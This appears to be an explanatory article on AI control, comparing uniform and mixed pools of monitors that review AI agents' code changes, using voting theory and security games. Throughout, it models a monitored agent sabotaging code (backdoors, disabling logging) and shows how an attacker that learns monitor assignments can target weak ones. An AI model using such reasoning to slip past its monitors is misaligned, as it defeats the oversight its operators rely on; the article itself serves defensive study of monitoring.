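# Mixed or uniform monitors for AI systems: how the best pool depends on what monitors know and share

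## The choice between equal and unequal monitors

AI agents are AI models that carry out tasks on their own, such as writing software or running experiments. Organisations that use them often have other AI models, programs or people monitor their work. An organisation with a limited budget has to choose between several monitors of about the same ability and a mix of very capable ones and cheap ones. Which is better depends largely on what the monitors can foresee, what they tell each other, and what the agent knows about them.

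The problem belongs to the field of AI control. CSET's *AI Control*, an explainer from a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the aim as getting useful work out of agents even when they intentionally misbehave. AI alignment tries to make agents that do not attempt misbehaviour. When AI systems do the overseeing, nobody has verified that the overseers are themselves aligned, a weakness of control that *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists among the open research problems.

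### One budget, two pools

Suppose a company's AI agents write most of its code and submit each change for review before it enters the company's software. Occasionally, an agent may slip in something harmful, such as a backdoor or a line that switches off logging. A weak review costs one cent and catches 45 percent of harmful changes, a middling one costs two cents and catches 60 percent, and a strong one costs four cents and catches 90 percent. The company will spend six cents on reviewing each change, which can buy three middling reviews or one strong review and two weak ones.

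The figures are invented, but the situation is common. In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Clinton reports that Anthropic's model Claude writes about 80 percent of the company's merged code, and calls Claude the "primary creator and reviewer". InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of roughly 90 percent for Claude Code, the company's coding tool, and mentions one change that went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. Other firms are moving the same way. Kerner's *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, in which 47 percent said their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote, and 45 percent named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software.

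A vendor of AI code review sponsored that survey, so the bottleneck figure needs independent support. Chen and Stratton (2026) provide some in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, which uses 300 million work events at 718 firms to compare firms that adopted AI tools at different times. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision, so part of the gain in coding speed never reached the finished product. Review is scarce enough that it matters how a firm allocates it.

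Firms can also choose between stronger and weaker monitors. Anthropic offers a light automatic reviewer and a heavier one that sends a team of agents to each change. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes the heavier one as more thorough and more expensive. OpenAI uses something close to a mixed pool. In the discussion of *How we monitor internal coding agents*, an OpenAI employee explained that the company relies mainly on its most powerful models as monitors, but that several different monitors, including older models, check every run.

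### Terms

A monitor is any model, program or person that reviews an agent's actions and can raise an alarm or block them. The attacker is whoever tries to get a harmful action past the monitors. In AI control, the attacker is the monitored agent. A company can plan against an attacker without believing that its agents are hostile, just as a bank audits tellers it has no reason to suspect.

A monitor's strength is how capable it is. Models of detection measure strength by the catch rate, which is the probability that a monitor flags a harmful action it reviews, while models of guards who move around measure it by speed. The miss rate is one minus the catch rate. A false alarm is a harmless action that a monitor flags. Catch rates mean little without false alarm rates, because a monitor that flags every change catches every harmful one. If agents submit 1,000 harmless changes a day and a monitor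 flags 5 percent of them, someone has to review 50 false alarms a day. Saying that one monitor is stronger than another therefore assumes that both raise false alarms at about the same rate, or that the stronger one catches more harmful actions and raises fewer false alarms.

A uniform pool is a set of equally strong monitors, such as the three middling reviewers. A mixed pool has the same total budget but contains monitors of unequal strength, such as the strong reviewer and the two weak ones. Mixing strengths is different from dividing labour, which means giving monitors different tasks. For example, one monitor can search for leaked passwords while another checks the program's logic, whether or not they are equally strong. The two often occur together because a firm that buys a strong monitor tends to give it the hard jobs. If the firm then sees good results, it may credit the mix of strengths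 when the division of labour caused them.

### Four meanings of "information"

*The Role of Heterogeneity in Autonomous Perimeter Defense Problems* (Adler, Mickelin and colleagues, 2022) studies fast and slow robots guarding a boundary. It finds that the value of mixing them depends on how much information the defenders have, meaning how far ahead they can see attacks coming. In a code-review department, "information" can mean at least three other things, and a company can have plenty of one kind and none of another.

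| Kind of information | Meaning | Example from code review |
|---|---|---|
| Foresight | How far ahead the monitors know the coming attacks | The monitors know on Monday which of the week's changes will carry sabotage, or they learn of each one only as it arrives. |
| Pooling | Combining what several monitors saw or concluded into one decision | Three reviewers each give a change a suspicion score, and the company blocks it if the sum is high. |
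| Coordination | Monitors choosing their actions jointly, for example by a shared secret random draw | A secret random number tells every reviewer which change to read, so that no two pick the same one by accident. |
| Attacker's view | What the attacker knows about the monitors | The agent knows nothing, or knows that one change in three goes to the strong reviewer, or knows that this change went to a weak one. |

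The foresight example looks odd because a reviewer who already knew which change was harmful would not need to review the changes. Robots on a boundary, by contrast, may see an intruder approaching from a distance. A company usually has a weaker kind of foresight. Its release calendar shows when changes to sensitive code are due, but not which of them are malicious.

Pooling and coordination are easy to confuse because both involve monitors sharing something, but they happen at different times. Monitors coordinate by settling who looks where before they look, and they can do this with a random number agreed in advance and no later messages. Pooling happens after they have looked and needs a channel to carry their findings. The attacker's view is what the attacker knows about the monitors, and it comes in degrees. Whether the attacker knows the actual assignment or only the odds of each one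 can matter a great deal, as a small game shows.

### Guarantees against an attacker who adapts

Game theory studies decisions whose outcomes depend on what others decide. It suits monitoring because a capable agent may adapt to the checks it faces. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, treats AI agents as strategic for a similar reason, which is that safety methods should keep working as agents become more capable.

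In a zero-sum game, whatever one side gains the other loses. Code review becomes such a game if the company cares only about the chance of catching a harmful change and the attacker cares only about escaping. Suppose two changes arrive together, one to the login code and one to the billing code. The attacker can sabotage either, and the company's monitor can read only one. It catches 90 percent of sabotage in login code but only 60 percent in billing code, which is harder to follow. If the monitor always reads the login change, an attacker who learns this can sabotage the billing code and always escape. If it always reads the billing change, the attacker can do the same with the login code.

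The company does better with a randomised strategy, a plan that chooses among actions with set probabilities. (Game theorists say "mixed strategy", which has nothing to do with a mixed pool.) Let the monitor read the login change with probability p. It then catches login sabotage with probability 0.9p and billing sabotage with probability 0.6(1 − p). An attacker who knows p will go wherever the smaller number is, so the company should make the smaller number as large as possible. That happens when the two are equal:

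0.9p = 0.6(1 − p), so p = 0.4, and the chance of a catch is 0.36 either way.

The monitor reads billing more often, where it is worse at catching sabotage, because reading billing less often would make it the better target. This guarantees the company at least a 36 percent chance of a catch, whatever the attacker does. The attacker can hold the chance to 36 percent, whichever change the monitor reads, by sabotaging the login code with probability 0.4 and the billing code otherwise. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions has a value, a single figure that both players can guarantee in this way.

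This calculation assumes the attacker knows how likely the monitor is to read each change, but not which one it will read. If the attacker knew that too, it would pick the other change, and the company's 36 percent would fall to zero.

In a leader-follower game, or Stackelberg game, the defender first commits to a randomised strategy, and the attacker observes it and chooses the best response. This fits a company whose review rules stay the same for weeks while its agents submit thousands of changes. If both sides instead choose at the same time, the usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side can gain by changing only its own. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, point out that both approaches give the same answer in finite two-person zero-sum games, so a defender loses nothing by announcing its probabilities.

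Outside zero-sum games, commitment can pay. Korzhyk and colleagues give a small example in which the leader chooses between actions a and b, and the follower between c and d. The payoffs, leader's first, are:

| | c | d |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| b | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

When both choose at once, the leader plays a, which gives it a higher payoff than b whatever the follower does. The follower responds with c, and the leader gets 1. If the leader instead commits to choosing a or b by a fair coin toss, the follower expects 0.5 from either action. If the follower breaks this tie in the leader's favour by playing d, the leader gets 2.5 on average. The tie-breaking assumption matters little, because the leader can usually shift the odds slightly so that the follower strictly prefers d.

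Real security problems are rarely zero-sum, since an attacker may want publicity while the defender worries about repair costs. Some attackers also can't observe the defence. Korzhyk and colleagues give the example of undercover officers, whom an attacker may find too much effort to watch for, and an AI agent that has never seen its company's review rules is in a similar position.

### Pursuit, perimeters and patrols

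Much of the theory comes from three families of models: pursuit-evasion games, perimeter-defence games and security games. In pursuit-evasion games, pursuers try to catch evaders. The mathematician Rufus Isaacs, who had worked on such problems at the RAND Corporation, set out the theory in his 1965 book *Differential Games*. He also posed the target-guarding problem, in which a pursuer must keep an evader out of an area. In perimeter defence, which grew out of that problem, defenders move around the edge of a region and try to be wherever an intruder arrives. *Optimal Strategies for Guarding a Compact and Convex Target Set* (2021) follows Isaacs in splitting the two-player problem into a "game of kind", which determines who wins, and a "game of degree", which determines by how much. With many players the equations can become too large to solve, as *Cooperative Team Strategies for Multi-player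 Perimeter-Defense Games* (2019) explains, so researchers have approximated the contest as a set of two-player games. In security games, which came later and from police work, a defender spreads limited resources over several targets and an attacker chooses where to strike. The software ARMOR has used such a game since 2007 to randomise road checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles airport, as *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016) recounts. *AI for Social Impact* (2020), whose authors worked on the system, calls it the first deployed use of game theory for operational security that they know of.

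These models apply only partly to AI monitors. In the perimeter model, a guard at the right spot always stops the intruder, but a reviewer who reads the right change may still miss the sabotage. The basic security game also leaves out the benefit of a second opinion, because it counts several resources on a target the same as one.

### What the comparison holds fixed

Faster defenders are always better than slower ones, so anyone comparing teams must first decide, in Adler and colleagues' words, "what we want to hold constant". Their main experiments fixed the number of defenders and the sum of their speeds, and varied each defender's share of that sum. A comparison of pools of AI monitors could fix total strength, average catch rate or budget.

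Pools with the same total strength have the same average catch rate only if they have the same number of monitors. Two strong reviewers at 90 percent and three middling ones at 60 percent both total 180 points, but the first pool averages 90 percent and the second 60. At the prices above, the first pool costs eight cents and the second costs six.

Comparing pools by cost makes the result depend on what each review costs. In the code-review case, the two pools cost the same and have the same average catch rate, 60 percent, but only because the example assumes that each extra cent buys another 15 points. If the four-cent review caught 75 percent instead of 90, the mixed pool's average would drop to 55 percent at the same cost. If the one-cent review caught 55 percent instead of 45, the mixed pool's average would rise to about 67 percent. Neither change would show whether unequal monitors work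 better together than equal ones.

The natural starting point for theory is to compare pools of monitors with the same average strength, because this isolates the effect of inequality. A buyer, however, has to compare pools that cost the same. A mixed pool that does better than a uniform one at equal average strength can do worse at equal cost if strong monitors are overpriced for what they catch, and the advantage can reverse whenever a cheap model improves.

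## When every monitor reviews the same case

In the simplest arrangement, every monitor reads every change. An attacker then gains nothing by learning who reads what, and a pool's performance depends only on its members' strengths and the rule for combining their verdicts. The calculations here assume that monitors do not see each other's verdicts and that their errors are independent, meaning that one monitor's miss does not change the chance that another misses. The errors of AI models that judge the same material are often not independent, because the models share training data, designs and prompts, as Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) point out in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*.

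### One alarm is enough

Suppose the company blocks a change as soon as any monitor flags it. A harmful change then gets through only if every monitor misses it, so the pool's miss rate is the product of the individual miss rates. Three monitors that each catch 70 percent of harmful changes have a pool miss rate of 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, so they catch 97.3 percent together. One monitor that catches 90 percent and two that each catch 60 percent have the same average catch rate, but their pool miss rate is 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.016, so they catch 98.4 percent together.

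A pool with unequal miss rates does better than a uniform one with the same average. If two monitors have miss rates m + d and m − d, their joint miss rate is m² − d², which is largest when d is zero. Replacing an unequal pair with two monitors at the pair's average therefore makes the pool worse, and the worst pool with a given average is the one whose members all have the same miss rate. In the code-review example, the three middling reviewers together catch 93.6 percent of harmful changes, while the strong reviewer and the two weak ones catch 97.0 percent. The mixed pool costs the same and lets through fewer than half as many harmful changes.

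The same inequality means that a mixed pool flags more harmless changes than a uniform one. The pool leaves a harmless change unflagged only if every monitor does, and for a given average false alarm rate, that is most likely when all the rates are equal. If three monitors each flag 5 percent of harmless changes, the pool flags 14.3 percent. If the rates are 1, 7 and 7 percent, the pool flags 14.4 percent, even though the average is the same.

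That increase is tiny, about one more false alarm per thousand harmless changes. When false alarms are rare, two monitors seldom flag the same harmless change, so the joint rate stays close to the sum of the individual rates, 15 percent here, however that total is divided among the monitors. The increase is larger when monitors raise more false alarms. At an average false alarm rate of 30 percent, three monitors with equal rates together flag 65.7 percent of harmless changes, while monitors with rates of 10, 40 and 40 percent flag 67.6 percent.

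A company that finds even 14 percent too many can require more monitors to agree before it blocks a change. The strictest rule is unanimity, which blocks a change only if every monitor flags it. The pool's catch rate is then the product of the individual rates, so inequality now lowers it. The three 70 percent monitors together catch 34.3 percent of harmful changes, while the unequal trio catches 32.4 percent. Most practical rules fall between these extremes.

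### Majority votes

Under majority rule, each monitor votes yes or no on whether a change is harmful, and the company follows the majority. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose for now that each monitor is as accurate on harmful changes as on harmless ones, so one number describes its accuracy.

The marquis de Condorcet studied such votes in 1785. His jury theorem concerns independent voters who all have the same accuracy, above one half. It shows that the majority of a larger group is more often right, and that its accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows. Three voters with an accuracy of 70 percent are right by majority 78.4 percent of the time. The theorem does not cover voters of unequal accuracy, such as one at 90 percent and two at 60 percent, but the sum is short:

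- all three are right with probability 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.324;
- the strong voter and exactly one weak voter are right with probability 0.9 × 0.48 = 0.432;
- only the two weak voters are right with probability 0.1 × 0.36 = 0.036.

The total is 79.2 percent, so the mixed trio wins by less than one point.

The general result comes from Hoeffding (1956), in *On the Distribution of the Number of Successes in Independent Trials*. Hoeffding considered n independent trials with an average success probability p, and two whole numbers b and c with b ≤ np ≤ c. The probability that the number of successes falls between b and c is lowest when all the trials have the same success probability (except in the trivial case where b is 0 and c is n). To apply this to a jury with an odd number of members, let a success be a correct vote, set b to the smallest majority, (n + 1)/2, and set c to n. The equal jury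 is then the one least likely to reach a correct majority, provided that np is at least (n + 1)/2. Dividing by n gives the condition on the average:

p ≥ 1/2 + 1/(2n).

For three voters the average accuracy must be at least 66.7 percent, for five 60 percent, and for nine about 55.6 percent. Kanazawa (1998), in *A brief note on a further refinement of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, credits Philip Boland with applying Hoeffding's inequality to juries in 1989. Boland used it to show that a majority vote among voters of unequal accuracy is right more often than the average voter when the average accuracy is above this level. Kanazawa added the comparison between juries whose members differ in accuracy and juries whose members are equally accurate.

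Variation in the number of correct votes explains the condition. For a given average accuracy, that number varies most when all voters are equally accurate, as Hoeffding notes. If the expected number of correct votes reaches a majority, variation mostly does harm, and an unequal group has less of it. If the expected number falls short, variation helps, because the group needs more correct votes than expected to reach a majority.

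Three voters with an average of 60 percent can expect 1.8 correct votes when they need two. Here the advantage of inequality can reverse:

| Accuracies | Average | Majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 70%, 70%, 70% | 70% | 78.4% |
| 80%, 70%, 60% | 70% | 78.8% |
| 90%, 60%, 60% | 70% | 79.2% |
| 60%, 60%, 60% | 60% | 64.8% |
| 80%, 50%, 50% | 60% | 65.0% |
| 100%, 40%, 40% | 60% | 64.0% |

In the last row, a voter who is never wrong is outvoted whenever both of the others are wrong, which happens 36 percent of the time. *More, better or different?* (Arrhenius and Markström 2024) states the result for any fixed average above one half, but this row shows that the result needs a further condition for small groups.

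The row above it, with voters at 80, 50 and 50 percent, does better than the equal trio although its average is also too low for Hoeffding's condition, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary. *On the Distribution of the Number of Successes in Independent Trials* (Gleser, 1975) extended Hoeffding's inequality to pairs of unequal groups, where averaging the strengths in one group produces the other. *The Reliability of k out of n Systems* (Boland and Proschan, 1982) then gave a test that applies to each member instead of to the average. That paper is about machines that work as long as at least k of their n parts work, but the same mathematics applies to a pool that blocks a change when at least k of its n monitors flag it.

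Suppose the pool flags a case when at least k of its n monitors raise an alarm. Spreading the monitors' catch rates further apart while keeping their average the same raises the pool's catch rate if every monitor's rate is above (k − 1)/(n − 1), and lowers it if every rate is below. This dividing line is zero when one alarm is enough, so unequal rates always help, and one when the monitors must be unanimous, so unequal rates always hurt. For a majority of an odd number of monitors, it is one half, so a mixed pool can do worse than a uniform pool with the same average only if at least one of its monitors has a catch rate below one half.

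Boland and Proschan illustrate the two sides with a rule that needs three of four members to succeed, which puts the dividing line at two thirds. Above the line, members with success rates of 100, 90, 80 and 70 percent meet the rule 90.2 percent of the time, compared with 89.0 percent for four members at 85 percent. Below it, the mixed group does worse. Members at 60, 50, 30 and 20 percent meet the rule 16.2 percent of the time, compared with 17.9 percent for four members at 40 percent.

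The theorem implies that unequal false alarm rates reduce the pool's false alarms under any rule that requires at least two alarms, because good monitors have rates far below the line for such rules. With rates of 1, 7 and 7 percent, a majority wrongly flags about 6.2 harmless changes in a thousand, compared with 7.3 when all three rates are 5 percent.

The two six-cent pools show how much the rule matters. If every reviewer has a false alarm rate of 5 percent, moving from "any alarm" to a majority cuts the false alarms in either pool from 143 per thousand harmless changes to about 7. But both the pool of one strong and two weak reviewers and the pool of three middling ones now catch only 64.8 percent of harmful changes, so the mixed pool's whole advantage came from the rule that one alarm is enough. The weak reviewers, at 45 percent, are below the 50 percent line and the strong one is above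 it, and with these figures the two effects cancel exactly.

### Giving better monitors more weight

A plain majority wastes what the company may know about its monitors. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, ask how a group of unequal members should combine its votes. If the errors are independent and both answers are equally likely beforehand, the best rule is a weighted vote in which a member with accuracy p has the weight

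w = log(p / (1 − p)).

They credit the result to unpublished 1979 work by Shapley and to Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush, who published it in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982).

The formula follows from Bayes' rule. A monitor that is 90 percent accurate is nine times as likely to answer "harmful" when the change is harmful as when it is harmless. A "harmful" vote from it therefore multiplies the odds that the change is harmful by nine, and a "harmless" vote divides them by nine. For a 60 percent monitor, the factor is 1.5. If the votes are independent, their factors multiply, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum of weights. A monitor's weight depends only on its own accuracy, so it stays the same when others join or leave the pool.

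In the mixed trio, the strong monitor's factor of 9 exceeds the weak monitors' combined factor of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, so it always outvotes them, and the trio's accuracy rises from 79.2 percent to 90 percent. Weights don't help the equal trio. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025), which derives weights for groups of language models, notes that a plain majority is the best rule when all members are equally accurate, for example when the votes are repeated samples from one model. Under a plain majority, the mixed trio is 0.8 points more accurate than the equal trio, and knowing which monitor is the strong one adds another 10.8 points.

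This result gives little support to mixed pools, because the strong monitor alone would also have been right 90 percent of the time. Weaker monitors improve a weighted verdict only if they can sometimes change it. If two monitors are each 60 percent accurate, a third decides the verdict alone once its accuracy passes about 69 percent. Two equally accurate monitors must each be at least 75 percent accurate for their combined vote to carry as much weight as that of a 90 percent accurate monitor.

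Weak members contribute more when there are several strong ones. Shapley and Grofman consider five people with accuracies of 90, 90, 60, 60 and 60 percent. Either of the two strongest alone is right 90 percent of the time, but a simple majority of the five is right only 87.7 percent of the time. With suitable weights, the group reaches 92.7 percent. Under these weights, the two strongest decide when they agree, and a majority of the other three decides when they disagree. Five members who were each 72 percent accurate, the same average, would be right 86.2 percent of the time.

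Even when the weak monitors' votes cannot change a verdict, they can also help the company judge how much to trust it. When the strong monitor in the trio calls a change harmful, the probability of harm is 95 percent if both weak monitors agree and 80 percent if both disagree with it. The company could then pay for another review of the doubtful cases.

Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, tested something close to this on four benchmarks where 38 to 174 AI judges chose the better of two answers. For each benchmark, Li used half the cases, with known answers, to set the judges' weights and correct the resulting probabilities, then tested the results on the other half. Keeping only the five most accurate judges made the probabilities worse than keeping them all. The log loss, a penalty that grows when a confident prediction turns out wrong, rose by 19 to 123 percent. Without the correction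 step, however, dropping weak judges could improve plain accuracy. The full panel's benefit was better confidence estimates, so it matters most to a company that acts on them.

The formula can also use votes from monitors that are usually wrong. It gives a monitor with 30 percent accuracy a negative weight, which reverses its vote. Li points out that such a judge is as informative as one that is right 70 percent of the time. With the right weights, the trio at 100, 40 and 40 percent is always right, so the losses in the majority table came from counting votes equally.

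#### Alarms and silences

Real monitors rarely have equal miss and false alarm rates. Balasubramanian and colleagues give the general form of the weighting for independent judges, with a separate weight for each possible answer. An alarm multiplies the odds that a change is harmful by the monitor's catch rate divided by its false alarm rate. If the monitor raises no alarm, the odds are multiplied by its miss rate divided by the share of harmless changes it lets pass.

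As a result, the strong code reviewer no longer outvotes the two weak ones, since two alarms from reviewers that seldom raise false ones are stronger evidence of harm than its silence is evidence against it. If every reviewer has a false alarm rate of 5 percent, an alarm from the strong reviewer multiplies the odds of harm by 18, and its silence divides them by 9.5. A weak reviewer's alarm multiplies the odds by 9, but its silence divides them only by about 1.7, because it misses more than half of all sabotage. The odds therefore rise by a factor of 8.5 if both weak reviewers raise the alarm and the strong one is silent, and by a factor of 6 if only the strong reviewer raises it.

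Harmful changes are also much rarer than harmless ones. Shapley and Grofman observe that unequal starting odds call for a different threshold but don't change how much weight each vote gets. Suppose one change in a thousand is harmful, and one weak reviewer flags a change that the other two pass. The odds of harm are then about 1 to 1,800, lower than before the review. A company that blocks the change is acting as if a missed backdoor is at least 1,800 times as bad as a false alarm. That may well be right for code that protects a model's weights or its logs, and wrong for a change to a help page.

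#### When strengths are uncertain

To set the weights, the company needs to know how accurate its monitors are. It has to estimate this from test cases with known answers, and an estimate from a short test can be far off. A monitor that gets three out of three test cases right has an estimated accuracy of 100 percent, which gives it an infinite weight.

Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, compare several remedies. A cautious one weights each monitor by its estimated accuracy minus one half, which can never become large. Another assumes that every accuracy is equally likely, which in effect adds one correct and one incorrect answer to each monitor's record. A monitor with three correct answers out of three is then treated as having four correct and one incorrect, an accuracy of 80 percent. In a simulation of five experts with accuracies chosen to favour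 the exact formula, estimated log-odds weights became the best choice at about 13 test cases per expert. When the accuracies were drawn at random, those weights needed about 60 cases to overtake the cautious ones, and the method with the two added answers did best throughout.

Sixty labelled cases are practical to collect if the company can plant its own sabotage and record which monitors find it. Keeping the records current is harder, since a new version of a monitor may need a new test. If the company skips the tests and counts all votes equally, the majority vote of its three monitors is right 79.2 percent of the time, even though one of them alone is right 90 percent of the time.

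### What a fixed average assumes about prices

All the comparisons so far that favour unequal pools hold the average strength fixed. Arrhenius and Markström warn against reading them as evidence for diversity. An unequal group can match the average of an equal one only if some of its members are better than that average, and its advantage comes from those members. They explain that, by Hoeffding's results, the best possible group of three with an average accuracy of 70 percent has accuracies of 100, 100 and 10 percent. Its majority is always right because two members are never wrong, so the third member's vote makes no difference.

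A fixed average matches a fixed budget only if every extra percentage point costs the same, as in the code-review example. Derman, Lieberman and Ross (1972), in *Assembly of Systems Having Maximum Reliability*, considered this case for a manufacturer who can choose how reliable each part of a machine will be, as long as the reliabilities add up to a fixed total. If the machine needs every part to work, the parts should be equally reliable. If it needs only one working part, and the total is less than one, the manufacturer should give one part all the reliability and the others none. For monitors under the "any alarm" rule, the second result favors a single monitor over a mix.

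The price per point of strength is seldom constant. Suppose instead that a company buys strength as repeated independent looks, each of which costs one cent and misses half of all harmful changes. A monitor that takes k looks and raises the alarm if any of them finds something has a miss rate of 0.5 to the power k. Its cost is then proportional to minus the logarithm of its miss rate, so halving the miss rate always costs one more cent.

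Six cents buys three monitors with two looks each. Each catches 75 percent of harmful changes, so their joint miss rate is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25, or 1 in 64. The same money buys one monitor with four looks and two with one look each, which catch 93.75, 50 and 50 percent. Their joint miss rate is 0.0625 × 0.5 × 0.5, also 1 in 64. Every other division of the six looks gives the same result, because a harmful change has to get past all six however the company groups them. The joint false alarm rate is also the same for every division. At these prices, dividing the looks unequally neither helps nor hurts, even though the equal pool has the higher average catch rate, 75 percent compared with about 65.

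The repeated-looks example also gives a better way to compare real prices. Under the "any alarm" rule, the figure that matters for each kind of monitor is the factor by which one cent reduces the joint miss rate. For the code reviewers, it is:

- 0.55 for a weak review, which costs one cent and misses 55 percent;
- 0.63 for a middling review, the square root of 0.4, since it costs two cents;
- 0.56 for a strong review, the fourth root of 0.1, since it costs four.

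The kind of review with the smallest factor is the best buy. Six weak reviews, the cheapest kind, would catch 97.2 percent of harmful changes, slightly more than the mixed pool's 97.0 percent. The mixed pool beat the three middling reviews because middling reviews are poor value at these prices. A buyer who cares only about catches should spend the whole budget on the best-value kind, and would mix kinds only to use up leftover cents.

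False alarms are a reason to hesitate before choosing six reviews by the same cheap model. If each reviewer wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless changes, six reviewers together flag 26.5 percent and three flag 14.3 percent. The mixed pool therefore avoids nearly half of the false alarms, and its catch rate is lower by a fraction of a percentage point. The assumption that reviewers make independent errors is also least plausible when the same model does all six reviews.

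Whether a majority vote beats a single voter also depends on how accuracy grows with the resources each voter gets. Arrhenius and Markström divide a fixed amount of working time among voters who become more accurate as they study a question. In their basic model, a voter starts at 50 percent accuracy and gains in proportion to the time spent, up to 100 percent. If there is enough time to bring one voter to 80 percent, three voters sharing it reach only 60 percent each, and their majority is right 64.8 percent of the time. However much time is available, the three can do better only if they learn more than twice as fast as the single voter, perhaps by teaching each other. Three voters can also do better when accuracy has a ceiling. If no voter can exceed two thirds, extra time can't take a single voter past that level, but the majority of three voters who have reached it is right about 74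 percent of the time.

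## When monitors are assigned to different cases

Having several monitors read every change is expensive. A company can save money by assigning each change to a single monitor, or each monitor to one part of the agents' work. It then has to decide which monitor goes where, and an attacker who learns the assignments can target the work that weak monitors cover. Security games model this kind of problem.

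### The security game

In a security game, as Korzhyk and colleagues define it, the defender uses resources such as guards or patrol cars to cover targets. Each side has one payoff if the attacked target is covered and another if it isn't. These payoffs can vary by target, and the only requirement is that coverage helps the defender and hurts the attacker.

A defender who randomises gives each target a coverage probability, which is the chance that a resource is there when the attack comes. If a defender guards targets 1 and 2 on half of all days and targets 2 and 3 on the others, the coverage probabilities are 50, 100 and 50 percent. An attack on a target with coverage probability c gives the defender, on average,

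c × (payoff if covered) + (1 − c) × (payoff if uncovered),

and the attacker's average has the same form. The assignments matter only through c. Xu (2016), in *The Mysteries of Security Games*, uses this to put most of the basic security games into one framework, in which the defender chooses coverage probabilities directly instead of choosing among a vast number of assignments.

The usual solution is the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the defender first commits to coverage probabilities and the attacker then chooses the target that is best for it, breaking ties in the defender's favour. To find the best plan, the defender can work out, for each target, the best coverage probabilities that would lead the attacker to choose it, and then pick the best of these results.

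Defenders often don't know whether an attacker has studied the odds that each target is guarded. Korzhyk and colleagues prove that in many security games the defender can use the same plan either way. If every resource that can cover a group of targets can also cover any part of that group, the best strategy to announce is also a Nash equilibrium strategy. The proof assumes that the attacker strikes only once. When the attacker could strike several targets together, the best strategy to announce was not a Nash equilibrium strategy in a relatively large share of their test games. This weakens the guarantee for AI agents, since many copies of an agent can run at once and each can attempt sabotage. *Solving Stackelberg Games with Uncertain Observability*, by Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr, instead includes the defender's uncertainty about what the attacker can observe in the game.

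For monitors that can miss an attack, c becomes the probability that an attack meets a monitor and that the monitor flags it.

### Two channels and two monitors

Suppose AI agents can harm a company by changing its payment system or its website, and a separate monitor reads the changes to each. The company can buy two monitors that each catch 60 percent of harmful changes, or one that catches 80 percent and one that catches 40 percent. Both pairs have the same average catch rate, and they cost the same if every extra percentage point has the same price. An attacking agent makes one attempt and wants to cause the largest expected loss.

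Suppose the company loses 10 if an attack succeeds through either channel. The uniform pool misses 40 percent of attacks, so the expected loss is 4. With the mixed pool, the company can secretly toss a coin to decide which monitor reads which channel. An attack on either channel is then equally likely to face the strong monitor or the weak one, and the expected loss is again 4. If the attacker sees the result of the toss, it attacks the channel with the weak monitor, and the expected loss rises to 10 × 0.6 = 6.

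Now suppose that an attack through the website costs only 5. The uniform pool still loses 4, because the attacker goes for the payment system. If the company posts the strong monitor to the payment system for good, the expected loss is 10 × 0.2 = 2 there and 5 × 0.6 = 3 on the website, so the attacker chooses the website and the company loses 3. It can do slightly better by sometimes swapping the two. If the strong monitor reads payment changes with probability q, the expected losses are:

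- payment system: 10 × (0.6 − 0.4q) = 6 − 4q;
- website: 5 × (0.2 + 0.4q) = 1 + 2q.

They are equal when q = 5/6, and the loss is then about 2.67 on either channel.

| Harms | The attacker knows | Uniform pool loses | Mixed pool loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | only the odds | 4 | 4 |
| 10 and 10 | the actual assignment | 4 | 6 |
| 10 and 5 | only the odds | 4 | 2.67 |
| 10 and 5 | the actual assignment | 4 | 3 |

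The mixed pool does better because the uniform pool puts a stronger monitor on the website than the website needs. A website monitor that caught only 20 percent of attacks would hold the expected loss there to 4, which is no more than the attacker can already expect to cause by attacking the payment system. The mixed pool shifts some of the extra monitoring strength to the payment system, where an attack does more damage.

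The mixed pool's advantage therefore comes from unequal stakes, and keeping the assignment secret helps preserve it. The more the stakes differ, the less secrecy the company needs. If the attacker can see the assignment, the 80/40 pool beats the uniform one only when an attack on one channel would do more than 1.5 times as much harm as an attack on the other. With harms of 10 and 8, for example, an attacker who sees the weak monitor on the website can expect to cause a loss of 4.8.

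A company can also avoid having to keep its assignments secret by using stronger monitors where the potential harm is greater. Suppose the potential harm is 10 on the payment system and 5 on the website. If a monitor with a 73.3 percent catch rate is permanently assigned to the payment system and one with a 46.7 percent catch rate to the website, the expected loss is 2.67 on either channel. This equals the loss under the best randomised plan for the 80/40 pool, which has the same average strength.

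The argument extends to any number of channels with one monitor each. Randomly rotating the monitors among the channels gives each channel the pool's average catch rate. As long as the rotation stays secret, a mixed pool therefore does at least as well as a uniform pool with the same average.

### Screening more cases than the strong monitor can read

A strong monitor can seldom read every case in a real channel. Airports have the same problem with passengers. In *One Size Does Not Fit All*, Brown, Sinha and colleagues argue that screening everyone at the same level may be ineffective and undesirable, and they introduce the threat screening game as a way to vary the level of screening.

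*Practical Scalability for Stackelberg Security Games* (Sinha, Schlenker and colleagues, 2018) describes the game. An airport combines tools such as X-ray machines and metal detectors into screening teams. Teams differ in effectiveness, each tool can screen only a limited number of passengers, and every passenger must go through a team. The airport sorts passengers into categories by flight and risk level. An attacker chooses which flight to board, but the risk level the airport assigns them is random. The probability of catching an attacker in a category is the average effectiveness of the screening its passengers receive. If 30 of 100 passengers go through a team that catches 90 percent of attackers and the other 70 go through one that catches 50 percent, the probability is 62 percent.

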